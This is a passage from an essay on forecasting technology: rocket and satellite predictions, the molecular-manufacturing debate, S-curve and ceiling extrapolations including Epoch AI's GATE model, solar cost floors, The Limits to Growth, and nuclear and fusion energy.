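In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used the rocket equation to compare fuels for reaching space. A low orbit requires a speed of about 7.8 kilometres a second, and gravity and air resistance on the way up raise the requirement to about 9.4. Rearranging the equation gives the ratio of starting mass to final mass:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / v)

| Propellant | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio for 9.4 km/s |
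|---|---|---|
| Black powder | 0.8 | about 127,000 |
| Modern solid fuel | 2.7 | about 32 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 | about 8.5 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, Tsiolkovsky's estimate | 5.7 | about 5.2 |

A black-powder rocket that weighed 127 tonnes at lift-off would have one kilogram left, including its casing, after burning its powder. A hydrogen rocket would have nearly 12 percent of its starting mass left for tanks, engines and payload. Tsiolkovsky's estimate of the exhaust speed was about 30 percent too high, but the error did not affect his conclusion. Engineers can hope to build a rocket whose starting mass is 5 or 8.5 times its final mass, but not one where it is 127,000 times.

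Dropping empty tanks along the way makes the task easier. If tanks and engines take up 10 percent of a single-stage hydrogen rocket's mass, about 2 percent is left for payload. If two stages each supply half the speed, and each stage's tanks and engines weigh 10 percent of the rocket's remaining mass when it ignites, the payload rises to about 6 percent.

A rocket first reached space in 1944, 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, as Epoch AI notes in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which calls for more work of this kind. The first rocket to put a satellite into orbit followed in 1957 and burned kerosene instead of hydrogen. Tsiolkovsky was right about gunpowder, but some other solid fuels are stronger. In 1961 the American Scout rocket reached orbit on four solid-fuel stages.

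### Clarke's satellites

In October 1945 the British writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed using satellites to relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world. The design depends on one orbit. A satellite that circles the equator once in each rotation of the Earth stays above the same spot, so an aerial on the ground can point at it permanently. Newton's law of gravitation gives the orbit's radius:

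r³ = GMT² / 4π²

G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth, and T is the time the Earth takes to rotate once. The orbit's radius is about 42,000 kilometres, which puts the satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the ground. From that height one satellite can cover well over a third of the globe, and three can cover nearly all of it.

The first satellite to hold such a position, Syncom 3, went up in 1964. It weighed less than 70 kilograms and had no crew. Clarke had wrongly expected each relay to be a space station with living quarters, and a regular rocket service to relieve and supply the crew. Radio equipment in 1945 depended on vacuum tubes, which burned out and needed replacing, and the transistor was not invented until 1947.

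This mistake did not undermine Clarke's claim that such a system was possible, since the real one was easier to build than the one he described. But anyone who had used his stations to estimate the cost of satellite television, or the number of people who would work in orbit, would have been badly wrong. Clarke was also too cautious about the date, writing in a letter published that February that the idea was perhaps half a century away.

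Epoch AI concedes that it chose both successes to make its point, and that the method's record might look much worse if anyone could count the failures. The two cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

### A factory on a desktop

Molecular manufacturing is a harder case because the proposed machines are much further from anything engineers have made. In a 1981 paper, Drexler argued that learning to design proteins would open a path to molecular machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms precisely. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes in detail the end point of this path, a factory that would build large objects from small molecules by *mechanosynthesis*, chemistry in which machines bring the molecules together and so control where they react.

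Small machines can work fast because their parts travel short distances. A part that moves at the same speed over a millionth of the distance finishes in a millionth of the time. Drexler calculated that one device could carry out more than a million operations a second. But a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to build it. To finish within an hour, a factory would need more than 10¹⁶ such arms working at once.

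Drexler's answer was to build things in stages. The smallest machines turn molecules into blocks up to a micrometre across, and progressively larger machines join these into bigger pieces. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the full ten-stage system, which would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram of product in about an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could also copy itself in that time. Rintamaki gives the waste heat as 1.1 kilowatts, about as much as a small electric heater produces.

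At this scale heat makes everything shake. An arm with stiffness s has a typical displacement at its tip of

x = √(kT / s)

At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. Drexler designed the arms to be short and thick so that they would be stiff, and he estimated that they would make about one error in a trillion operations. If each operation placed one atom, a kilogram of product would contain about 50 trillion misplaced atoms. The factory and its products would therefore have to work despite errors.

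### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped form of carbon, argued that no such assembler could exist. He raised two problems in *Scientific American* in 2001. He thought a machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction site to control a reaction, and that there isn't enough room for that many "fingers". He also thought the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the machine couldn't release them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters in which the two men argued over these points.

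Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) show that machines can guide reactions without extra fingers. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said it would need water. Enzymes working in water cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. If Drexler wanted enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wrote, he was relying on a vast area of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

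Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, and keeping other molecules apart would prevent most unwanted reactions. If one reaction gave the wrong product, a designer could change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but rarely the right one, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

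Smalley's claim about water was too strong, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. Drexler's proposal also did not include the fingers. But the short list is a serious objection, because Drexler needs enough reliable reactions to build every part of the factory. Nobody can show from general principles that enough exist. Somebody has to study the reactions one by one, first by calculation and then in a laboratory.

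Phoenix argues that scientists who cannot find a specific error in the calculations should say "I don't know" instead of calling the machine impossible. That standard is fair for a complete calculation, but it works less well where a design leaves a component unspecified, because there are no details to check for errors.

### Jones and the National Research Council

The physicist Richard Jones concentrated on these unspecified parts. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, says that the book contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it and that its proposals do not obviously break physical laws, but that many vital components remain "black boxes". Jones also thought Drexler's supporters underestimated the strong attraction between surfaces and the random jostling by molecules that affect very small machines, especially at ordinary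 temperatures.

Jones accepted that living cells prove that some kind of molecular machinery is possible. But cells use soft, flexible molecules in water and exploit the random motion that a stiff machine has to resist. They therefore support the general claim that molecular machines can make things precisely, but give much less support to the idea of a diamond factory. Jones concluded that Drexler's version would be far harder to build than its supporters thought, and that softer approaches might bring benefits in medicine and computing much sooner.

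The US National Research Council took a similar view in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the government's nanotechnology programme. *Molecular manufacturing* (2010) reprints the review's concluding paragraph. The council accepted that people could make theoretical calculations, but found that the attainable error rates, speeds and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It said the best research paths could not be reliably predicted either, and favoured funding based on experimental demonstrations. The council described the theoretical studies as "visionary engineering analysis", according to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

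Drexler later cited the Academy's assessment as "favourable", which is generous. The council did not declare the factory impossible, but it thought nobody could yet predict speeds, error rates and efficiencies, and his lower bound is a claim about those quantities.

### Experiments so far

Researchers have made progress on the first steps. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials on nickel at 4 kelvin. Rintamaki considers a 2003 Japanese experiment more important. At 78 kelvin, a team used only mechanical force from the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back. This is direct evidence that atoms do not always stick to the tool, although the experiment tested only one element on one surface.

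Building upwards has proved much harder. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a small set of tools for assembling diamond atom by atom, but as of 2024 Rintamaki knew of no published experiment that had directly followed it up. In 2016 researchers made a rewritable one-kilobyte memory by moving single atoms, but it was flat. Nobody had used mechanosynthesis to make a motor, and an assembler was even further off. By October 2026 nobody had announced a working desktop factory or shown that one could make its own parts.

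Biochemists have made more progress on the first step of the route Drexler proposed in 1981. They can now design new proteins on a computer, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. *Nanosystems* works backwards from the finished factory through simpler machines, the earliest of which would operate in liquid. Jones complained that nobody had explained how to get from soft machines in liquid to hard ones in a vacuum, and protein design does not solve that problem.

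### From sound parts to a sound system

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, saw the danger in long chains of technical argument. In the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the popular book that preceded *Nanosystems*, he compared such an argument to "a very tall and slender tower". He recommended supporting each important step in several ways before starting the next.

Drexler turned this idea into a calculation, which Freitas and Merkle repeat. Suppose a machine needs five subsystems, such as a motor and a vacuum pump, and that engineers have ten options for each. If every option has an independent 50 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten fail is only about one in a thousand. The chance that every subsystem has at least one working option is

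(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.995

So a machine can be nearly certain to work even when each option for its subsystems is uncertain. But the probability depends heavily on the chance that each option works and on the number of subsystems. If each option has a 10 percent chance of working instead of 50, the probability falls from 0.995 to about 0.12. If the chance stays at 50 percent but the machine has a thousand subsystems instead of five, it falls to about 0.38.

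The weakest assumption is that the options fail independently. Ten motor designs may all fail for the same reason, such as friction between sliding surfaces being worse than anyone calculated. If there is a one in five chance that a shared problem would make every option fail, the machine's chance of working cannot exceed 80 percent, however many options engineers add. Parts that work on their own must also be compatible. A pump that leaks slightly may be good enough for the motor but ruin the chemistry.

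Some failures appear only after a whole system has run for a long time. Drexler assumed that damaged parts would fail quickly and visibly, but Rintamaki thinks this overlooks slow, hidden damage. He also reports that later studies of mechanical computing found more sources of friction than Drexler had included. Advocates acknowledge gaps too. Freitas and Merkle list the control of trillions of manipulators among the unresolved software problems, and *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* says earlier work gave only "incomplete and fragmentary answers" about practical use.

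Such faults do not necessarily make a design unworkable. If the drag on a part is proportional to its speed, the power it loses is proportional to the square of its speed. If drag at any given speed were a hundred times higher than expected, the factory could therefore run ten times slower and lose no more power than planned. It would take ten hours to make a kilogram, which would still be remarkable. Running the factory slowly would not make up for a missing chemical reaction, however. Sound components make a sound system more likely, but to show that the system would work, the designer must also show that the parts work together, which nobody has done for the desktop factory.

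### Hanson on the pace of progress

The economist Robin Hanson accepts much more of *Nanosystems* than Smalley or Jones did. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, he says that little in the book is likely to be very wrong and that physical law does allow a full nanotechnology. He objects to Drexler's later claims about how this technology would arrive. He points out that the same engineering analysis is consistent with steady progress for a few more centuries, and also with progress slowing tenfold and lasting for millennia.

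Hanson guessed that in the 27 years after *Engines of Creation* researchers had made 10 to 30 percent of the progress needed, and he concluded that one to three centuries remained. At a constant rate, the remaining time works out to about 60 to 240 years. This is a small slip in a rough guess, and he asked experts for better estimates.

He also accused Drexler of expecting nanotechnology "soon and suddenly". The record is mixed on whether Drexler expected it soon. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reported that Drexler's books had predicted success within a few decades, but by 2013 Drexler was writing that the path "will not be short" and that revolutionary results "will not come quickly".

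Hanson says Drexler's only argument for suddenness is that a finished nanotechnology could do many things quickly. He notes that jet planes can circle the world quickly, but that never meant the first industrial nation could conquer it. The analogy is imperfect because Drexler's factory, unlike a jet plane, might be able to copy itself.

How much this matters depends on how one measures progress. Drexler says the largest atomically precise structures grew from about a dozen atoms to about a million in a century. At that rate, reaching a one-kilogram object would take another 400 years. But a million-atom machine that copied itself every hour, given enough energy and raw material, would produce a kilogram of machines in less than three days. An early self-copying machine would make Hanson's steady progress a poor guide. However, Drexler's hourly copying time comes from his design for the finished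 factory, so it can't be used to estimate how long researchers would take to build the first self-copying machine.

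## Extrapolating a trend towards a limit

Hanson estimated when full nanotechnology would arrive by assuming that progress would continue at a steady rate to a known end point. Other forecasters expect growth to slow as it nears a limit. They usually draw an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off towards a maximum. To draw the curve, they need a value for that maximum, which they can rarely get from measurements of early growth.

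### The logistic equation

The simplest S-curve comes from the logistic equation:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

X is the growing quantity, t is time, a is the initial growth rate and M is the maximum. While X is tiny compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When X reaches half of M, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and it approaches zero as X approaches M. The solution is

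X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the time at which X reaches half of M. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, applies the equation to rabbits in a fenced field and to rumours, which spread in proportion both to the number of people who have heard them and to the number who haven't.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The table shows its growth with two different maxima and with none.

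| Year | No maximum | Maximum of 1,000,000 | Maximum of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 999 |

In year 5 the highest and lowest values differ by only 3 percent, which is too little to tell the curves apart if measurements are off by 5 percent. In year 20 they differ by a factor of a thousand.

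Modis calculates that once X reaches 13 percent of its maximum, the matching exponential is 15 percent higher, a gap he thinks most people would accept as clear. By then the maximum is less than eight times the present level. A quantity that had been doubling every year is at that point less than three years from halfway, so forecasters can detect the ceiling from the data only shortly before it matters.

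Even with statistical methods, it is hard to estimate the maximum, M, before growth nears it. In a test in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), estimates of M from early and middle measurements alone were extremely uncertain. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) shows that even perfect data may not determine M. Three perfect measurements are enough if growth is exactly logistic, but some other S-shaped curves are exactly exponential up to half the maximum and only then slow down. Below the halfway point, any amount of perfect data would fit many different values of M equally well.

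Modis, for example, fitted an S-curve to estimates of world population since the time of Christ and got a maximum of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way. He also says that population had reached 23 percent of the maximum. With about six billion people alive in 2000, that would make the maximum about 26 billion, so at least one of his figures must be wrong. When he fitted only the data since 1900, the curve was already bending by the 1980s.

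### Modis and Kurzweil

Forecasts that ignore limits can also be badly wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction in the 1900s to predict that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a more careful argument for continued exponential growth. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, but another takes over as the first levels off, so overall growth continues. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) counted five such technologies in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Using data on 49 machines, he found that computing speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He accepted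 that matter and energy set a limit, but thought that computing would not approach it this century. He called the pattern a law, but in Karl Popper's terms it is a trend, which can stop.

Modis replies that a series of small S-curves usually lies inside a larger one, which also levels off. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries. He also expects a pause between each curve and the next. In *there will be no singularity extended*, Modis (2011) relies on these pauses to rule out runaway growth before the middle of the century.

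Much of this dispute is about whether a new technology will arrive each time an old one reaches its limit. Kurzweil himself, replying to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, said that transport was at the top of its S-curve because communication now met many of the needs that travel once met. A successor therefore requires demand as well as an invention.

Both men made forecasts we can now check. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023. Epoch AI's *GATE* paper puts Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for AI training, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second for $30,000. That is 3 × 10¹³ per $1,000, roughly 1/600 of his forecast. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia charges far more than the chip costs to make and the two kinds of calculation differ. Computing kept growing, as Kurzweil expected, but the growth did not accelerate as his formula required.

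Modis's best-known miss concerns the internet. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) reported that 68 percent of Americans were online and that growth was slowing, and he declared the boom over. In his 2012 chapter he put the American ceiling at 72 percent and said the country had already reached it. The figure in FRED's *Internet users for the United States* stayed between about 70 and 75 percent from 2007 to 2015, which looked like strong support. It then rose to 85.5 percent in 2016, 92.7 percent in 2022 and 94.7 percent in 2024. The jump of 11 points in a single year suggests that the measurement method also changed, so the plateau may have been partly an artefact. Modis had also expected use outside America and Europe to reach a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years. By 2022 about two thirds of the world's population was online, according to the International Telecommunication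 Union.

Modis had said that a new growth phase might begin after about a decade of slow growth, and the American record roughly fits that. But this makes his 72 percent a temporary plateau, and a network built for only that share of Americans would still have been too small.

Modis also used S-curves to judge how close a whole technology was to exhaustion. He reasoned that product lifetimes lengthen until the middle of the technology's overall curve and then shorten. Windows XP had lasted longest before Microsoft replaced it, and its successors lasted little more than half as long, so he estimated that Windows technology would be 69 to 80 percent exhausted by 2012. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had. For transistors, Modis constrained his curve to level off by the late 2020s instead of deriving the ceiling from the data.

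A third forecast extrapolates from major milestones in history, such as the invention of agriculture. Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, notes that an exponential fit predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and says none appeared. His logistic fit puts the next one at around 2033. This is weak evidence, since he decides what counts as a milestone. Someone else might include the rise of deep learning in the 2010s.

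Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply the idea of successive curves to AI by fitting a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They conclude that the present wave was growing fastest around 2024 and will decline around 2035–2040 "if no fundamental technological innovation emerges". Their data end just before the supposed midpoint of the last curve, when its final height is still hard to estimate. A count of systems also doesn't measure what the systems can do. And the predicted decline assumes that no new technology will start another curve, whereas Kurzweil expects one to.

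### How GATE slows growth

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* puts a ceiling on hardware efficiency, H, which it measures in arithmetic operations per year for each dollar of hardware. Research spending sets a basic growth rate g, and the model then reduces it:

growth rate of H = g × (log Hmax − log H) / (log Hmax − log H₀)

H₀ is the starting level and Hmax is the ceiling, so the fraction falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling. Because the fraction uses logarithms, growth slows in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude covered. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting level, growth has already fallen by a third when H has risen tenfold. A logistic curve would have slowed by only about 1 percent at that point. GATE uses the same formula for software efficiency.

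To see what moving the ceiling does, suppose that g stays constant and would double H every two years without a ceiling.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level | Level after 20 years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 |
| 1,000,000 | 233 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 362 |
| None | 1,024 |

Research spending varies in the full model, so the table shows only the effect of the formula. Even a ceiling a billion times above the starting level cuts the result after 20 years by almost two thirds. A logistic curve with a ceiling of only 1,000 would have reached 506. So in GATE, both the user's guess about a remote limit and Epoch AI's choice of formula change the forecast for the next two decades. There is no physical reason for growth to slow in this particular way.

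Epoch AI justifies the ceilings with physical limits, such as Landauer's limit, and with standard algorithms whose running time already matches a theoretical minimum. Landauer's limit concerns energy, but H measures operations per dollar, so a forecaster has to make assumptions about the future cost of energy and chip manufacturing to convert one into the other.

Because computers give off heat, GATE also caps total usable computing at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, however much hardware people buy. Epoch AI got this figure by multiplying the best efficiency it expects from conventional chips, 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, by 1 percent of the solar energy that the Earth receives in a year. The solar energy is a measured quantity and the chip efficiency is a technological limit, but the 1 percent is a judgement about how much extra heat is acceptable, and doubling it would double the ceiling.

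### Cost floors for solar power

When a cost is falling, the limit is a floor rather than a ceiling. Many models that researchers use to plan cuts in carbon emissions include a minimum cost for solar power. Without one, a model whose costs fall with every doubling of production would eventually treat solar panels as almost free, even though panels will always need some material and labour.

The rival method is the experience curve, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936 for the cost of building aircraft:

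C = C₁x^(−b)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the total number of units made so far, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For solar panels, b is about 0.32, so each doubling has cut the price by about 20 percent. Ten doublings would cut it by almost 90 percent.

Rupert Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared 2,905 model projections of solar costs with actual costs. On average, the projections had the cost of installing a solar system falling by 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had it falling by as much as 6 percent. The cost actually fell by about 15 percent a year, which amounts to a drop of about 80 percent over the decade, compared with 23 percent in the average projection. Way and colleagues also showed that costs had fallen below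 floors that modellers had set. The floors were only part of the reason the projections were too high, because many models also limited how fast countries could install panels.

An experience curve would have done better, though not perfectly. The world's total solar capacity grew about eighteenfold in that decade, a little over four doublings. With costs falling 20 percent per doubling, the curve would have predicted a total drop of about 60 percent. This calculation uses the actual growth in capacity, which a forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess.

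Broader tests also favour simple curves. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several formulas on past data for 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, only slightly ahead of a simple exponential fall over time. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such methods with the opinions of energy experts and found that the formulas came closer to the real costs of 2019, but both approaches generally underestimated progress. Solar prices have since fallen further, with wholesale panels selling for around 10 cents a watt by 2024, although a glut in China had pushed some manufacturers into selling at a loss.

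Solar power may still have a minimum cost. The modellers' mistake was to estimate it from what they thought current designs and factories could achieve. Manufacturers then used thinner silicon, less silver and larger factories, which lowered the supposed minimum.

### *The Limits to Growth*

The most famous attempt to extrapolate trends towards physical limits is *The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues published in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and business leaders. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. It started with enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. As the stock shrank, extraction took up a growing share of the world's capital, leaving less for factories and farms. In the "standard run", industrial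 output peaked early in the twenty-first century and then collapsed, and population later fell. In a run with twice the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. *The Limits to Growth* presented these runs as projections, not exact predictions.

Their argument is strongest where exponential growth makes the exact size of a stock fairly unimportant. If a stock would last s years at the present rate of use, and use grows by a fraction g each year, it will last

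ln(1 + gs) / g

years. The book put known copper reserves at 36 years of current use, with use growing by 4.6 percent a year. The formula gives 21 years. With five times as much copper, it gives only 48.

But miners did not run out of copper in 1993, or in 2020. Since 1972 they have extracted more than twice the reserves the book listed, and known reserves are now about three times as large. Reserves include only the metal that companies have found and can extract profitably at current prices, so they grow when prices rise or methods improve. The amount of copper in the Earth's crust is finite, but it is so much larger than the reserves that it would hardly have affected a forecast for 1993.

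Economists made a similar objection to the whole model. Robert Solow argued in 1973 that the collapse was closer to an assumption than to a conclusion. World3 had no prices, so scarcity could not encourage people to save a resource, look for more of it or replace it. William Nordhaus criticised World3's predecessor for having too little data. *Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, added steady technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it, which postponed the collapse indefinitely. Dennis Meadows and his colleagues replied that the critics were themselves assuming endless exponential progress. The reply is fair, so neither side's model runs could settle how long such progress would last.

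Later researchers compared World3's projections with what happened. Graham Turner (2008) found that data for 1970–2000 matched the standard run better than the runs in which technology or social change prevented collapse. Gaya Herrington (2021), using a later version of the model, found that two other runs matched best. The run with doubled resources ends in collapse, and the run with very rapid technical progress ends in a much milder decline. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model's settings to fit recent data and still got a collapse, with some of the peaks later than before.

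Herrington's two best-fitting runs hardly differ before about 2020, so a close match up to then is poor evidence for either ending, although some readers took these studies as confirmation that collapse is coming. As with the logistic curves, the data come from the part of the run before growth stops. The stronger test is whether output falls when the model predicts it will. World industrial output was still growing in 2025, which is evidence against the timing of the original standard run but not yet against the versions with later peaks.

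### When a ceiling helps

A ceiling improves an extrapolation when the forecaster has evidence for it apart from the trend and when it applies to the quantity being extrapolated. The share of Americans who use the internet cannot exceed 100 percent, however fast it grew at first. For solar cells made of a single material, physics limits efficiency to about a third of the energy in sunlight. Good commercial panels already convert over a fifth, so ordinary panels cannot become three times more efficient, although cells that stack several materials can exceed the limit. The efficiency limit is almost no help in estimating the minimum price of a panel, which can keep falling after efficiency has stopped rising.

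The ceiling also has to be close enough to affect the forecast. A logistic curve stays within about 10 percent of an exponential until it reaches a tenth of its maximum. If the trend won't get that far during the forecast period, a forecaster using a logistic curve can leave the ceiling out and lose almost no accuracy. With a formula like GATE's, even a distant ceiling lowers the forecast from the start, so the estimate of the ceiling needs much better evidence.

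A ceiling is only a hidden guess when forecasters estimate it from the early part of the same trend, take it from the limits of current designs, or choose it to make the curve bend by a certain date. They can make the guess visible by running the extrapolation with several ceilings and with none, and publishing all the results. In the GATE example, the results would range from 79 to 1,024 times the starting level after 20 years.

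## From possible to actual, and when

Extrapolating a trend towards a limit takes for granted that people will keep improving the technology. An arrival claim needs an argument for that, and the usual one has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some technology could provide a certain capability without breaking the laws of nature.
2. The capability would be useful to someone.
3. Research and development continue.
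4. No lasting barrier stops people from building the technology, and they do not choose to leave it alone.
5. Therefore somebody will eventually build it.

None of the premises includes a rate of progress, so any date for the conclusion has to be based on something else. For example, a Fourmilab review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* says that machines more intelligent than any human will probably emerge this century, unless computing power stops growing, society collapses or people deliberately give up the technology. That timing depends on how fast computing power has been growing.

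The philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI would lead to more intelligent AI and then to something far more intelligent again, and he allowed for exceptions by qualifying each step with "absent defeaters". Rationally Speaking (2009), a blog whose author heard him present the argument and was unimpressed by it, explains the phrase as "absent anything that may get in the way". The phrase makes each step easier to accept by moving the uncertainty into the exceptions. Prinz (2013) thinks the argument still makes a substantive claim, but points out that its conclusion is only as likely as the absence of defeaters, such as natural disasters or a lack of motivation.

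### The completion conjecture and the finish line

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gave the argument its most careful wording and called it the *technological completion conjecture*. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He defines a possible technology as one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

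The conjecture is about capabilities, so it can still be true if a particular machine fails, as long as another machine does the same job. It covers only important and basic capabilities, though Bostrom does not define either word precisely. One version of the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* drops both words and makes the much bolder claim about every technological capability that physics allows. Bostrom also says that people who obtain a capability need not use it.

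He describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. He thinks one can accept the general idea without believing that the conjecture is strictly true. In his weaker version, people will probably obtain *most* such capabilities in the long run if development continues on a broad front.

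Bostrom imagines pouring sand into a large box to explain why the order of research should not matter in the end. The sand is research effort, and the box is the set of obtainable capabilities. Where someone pours determines which corners fill first, but with enough sand the whole box fills. A neglected capability may become easy once scientists have better instruments, or they may reach it by an indirect route. The analogy holds only if no corner is sealed off and sand stays where it lands, but engineers can lose skills that nobody practises. It also leaves out the size of the box and the rate of pouring, so it can't be used to predict when the box will be full.

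Drexler had made a related argument in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He compared technological development to a race in which natural law sets the finish line, so the end is predictable but the path and pace are not. He thought competition between companies and between states made stopping almost impossible. In his Second Law, which Edge prints beside the First, he states that a technology close to the physical limits, where the race ends, "must build with atomic precision".

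Bostrom makes continued research an explicit condition, while Drexler relies on competition to ensure it. But competitors pursue whatever is profitable, which may be far from any physical limit. Jet airliners reached about 900 kilometres an hour around 1960 and still cruise at roughly that speed, because airlines found that cheaper seats attracted more passengers than faster flights.

### Energy in the atom

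By 1903 physicists knew that atoms contained a great deal of energy, but nobody knew how to speed up its release. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical change.

Thirty years later Rutherford reviewed the subject at a meeting in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, says he warned people who hoped for power from transmuting atoms that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". Newspapers reported a narrower claim, that nobody could use atomic energy with the knowledge and equipment of the time.

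He had good reasons for the narrower claim. At the same meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described splitting lithium by firing protons at it. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the energy of the proton that caused it. But at 250,000 volts only about one proton in a billion split an atom, so the experimenters put in more than ten million times as much energy as they got out. This was a technological limit on bombarding atoms with charged particles, which nuclei repel. Nuclei don't repel neutrons, which have no charge, and *Nature*'s report of the talk described the neutron as "a very powerful weapon of research".

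The physicist Leo Szilard was in London when he read about Rutherford's remark. *England 1933* (1967), a typescript of his recollections, says he was thinking about it on a walk that autumn when he saw that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more. The year before, he had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic power and atomic bombs without thinking it might come true. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke, but historians dispute the exact day.

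The Society also says that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942. That gives him too much credit, because he did not know which element would work. His 1934 patent application suggested beryllium, but the reaction he proposed absorbs energy overall. He needed to know that neutrons split uranium, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in December 1938. Within a few months several teams had shown that each split releases more than one neutron on average.

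The evidence that usable atomic energy would arrive was therefore very different in 1903, 1933 and 1939. In 1903 physicists knew that the energy was there, but not whether a machine could release it. A kilogram of granite has the same mass-energy as Lloyd's ultimate laptop, and nobody knows a practical way to extract it. In 1933 Szilard had a mechanism but knew of no material that would make it work. By the spring of 1939 physicists had both, and the first reactor ran less than four years later. Tsiolkovsky was in a better position in 1903, since he already knew both the mechanism and the fuels for his rockets. A forecaster who said in 1903 that people would one day use atomic energy would have been right, but partly by luck, because nothing known at the time implied that uranium releases spare neutrons.

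### Controlled fusion

Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, has the opposite history. Physicists have known for most of a century that it is possible, because it powers the Sun, and in 1952 the United States set it off in a hydrogen bomb. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

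Physicists also knew early on how far they had to go. A fusion fuel has to be hot enough, dense enough and insulated for long enough, and multiplying these three quantities gives a measure of progress called the triple product. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, researchers raised the best value in machines that hold the fuel with magnets by a factor of about ten thousand, or one doubling every two and a quarter years. The best value was then within a factor of about four, or two more doublings, of what a power plant would need. Someone extending the trend would have expected power-plant conditions soon after 2000.

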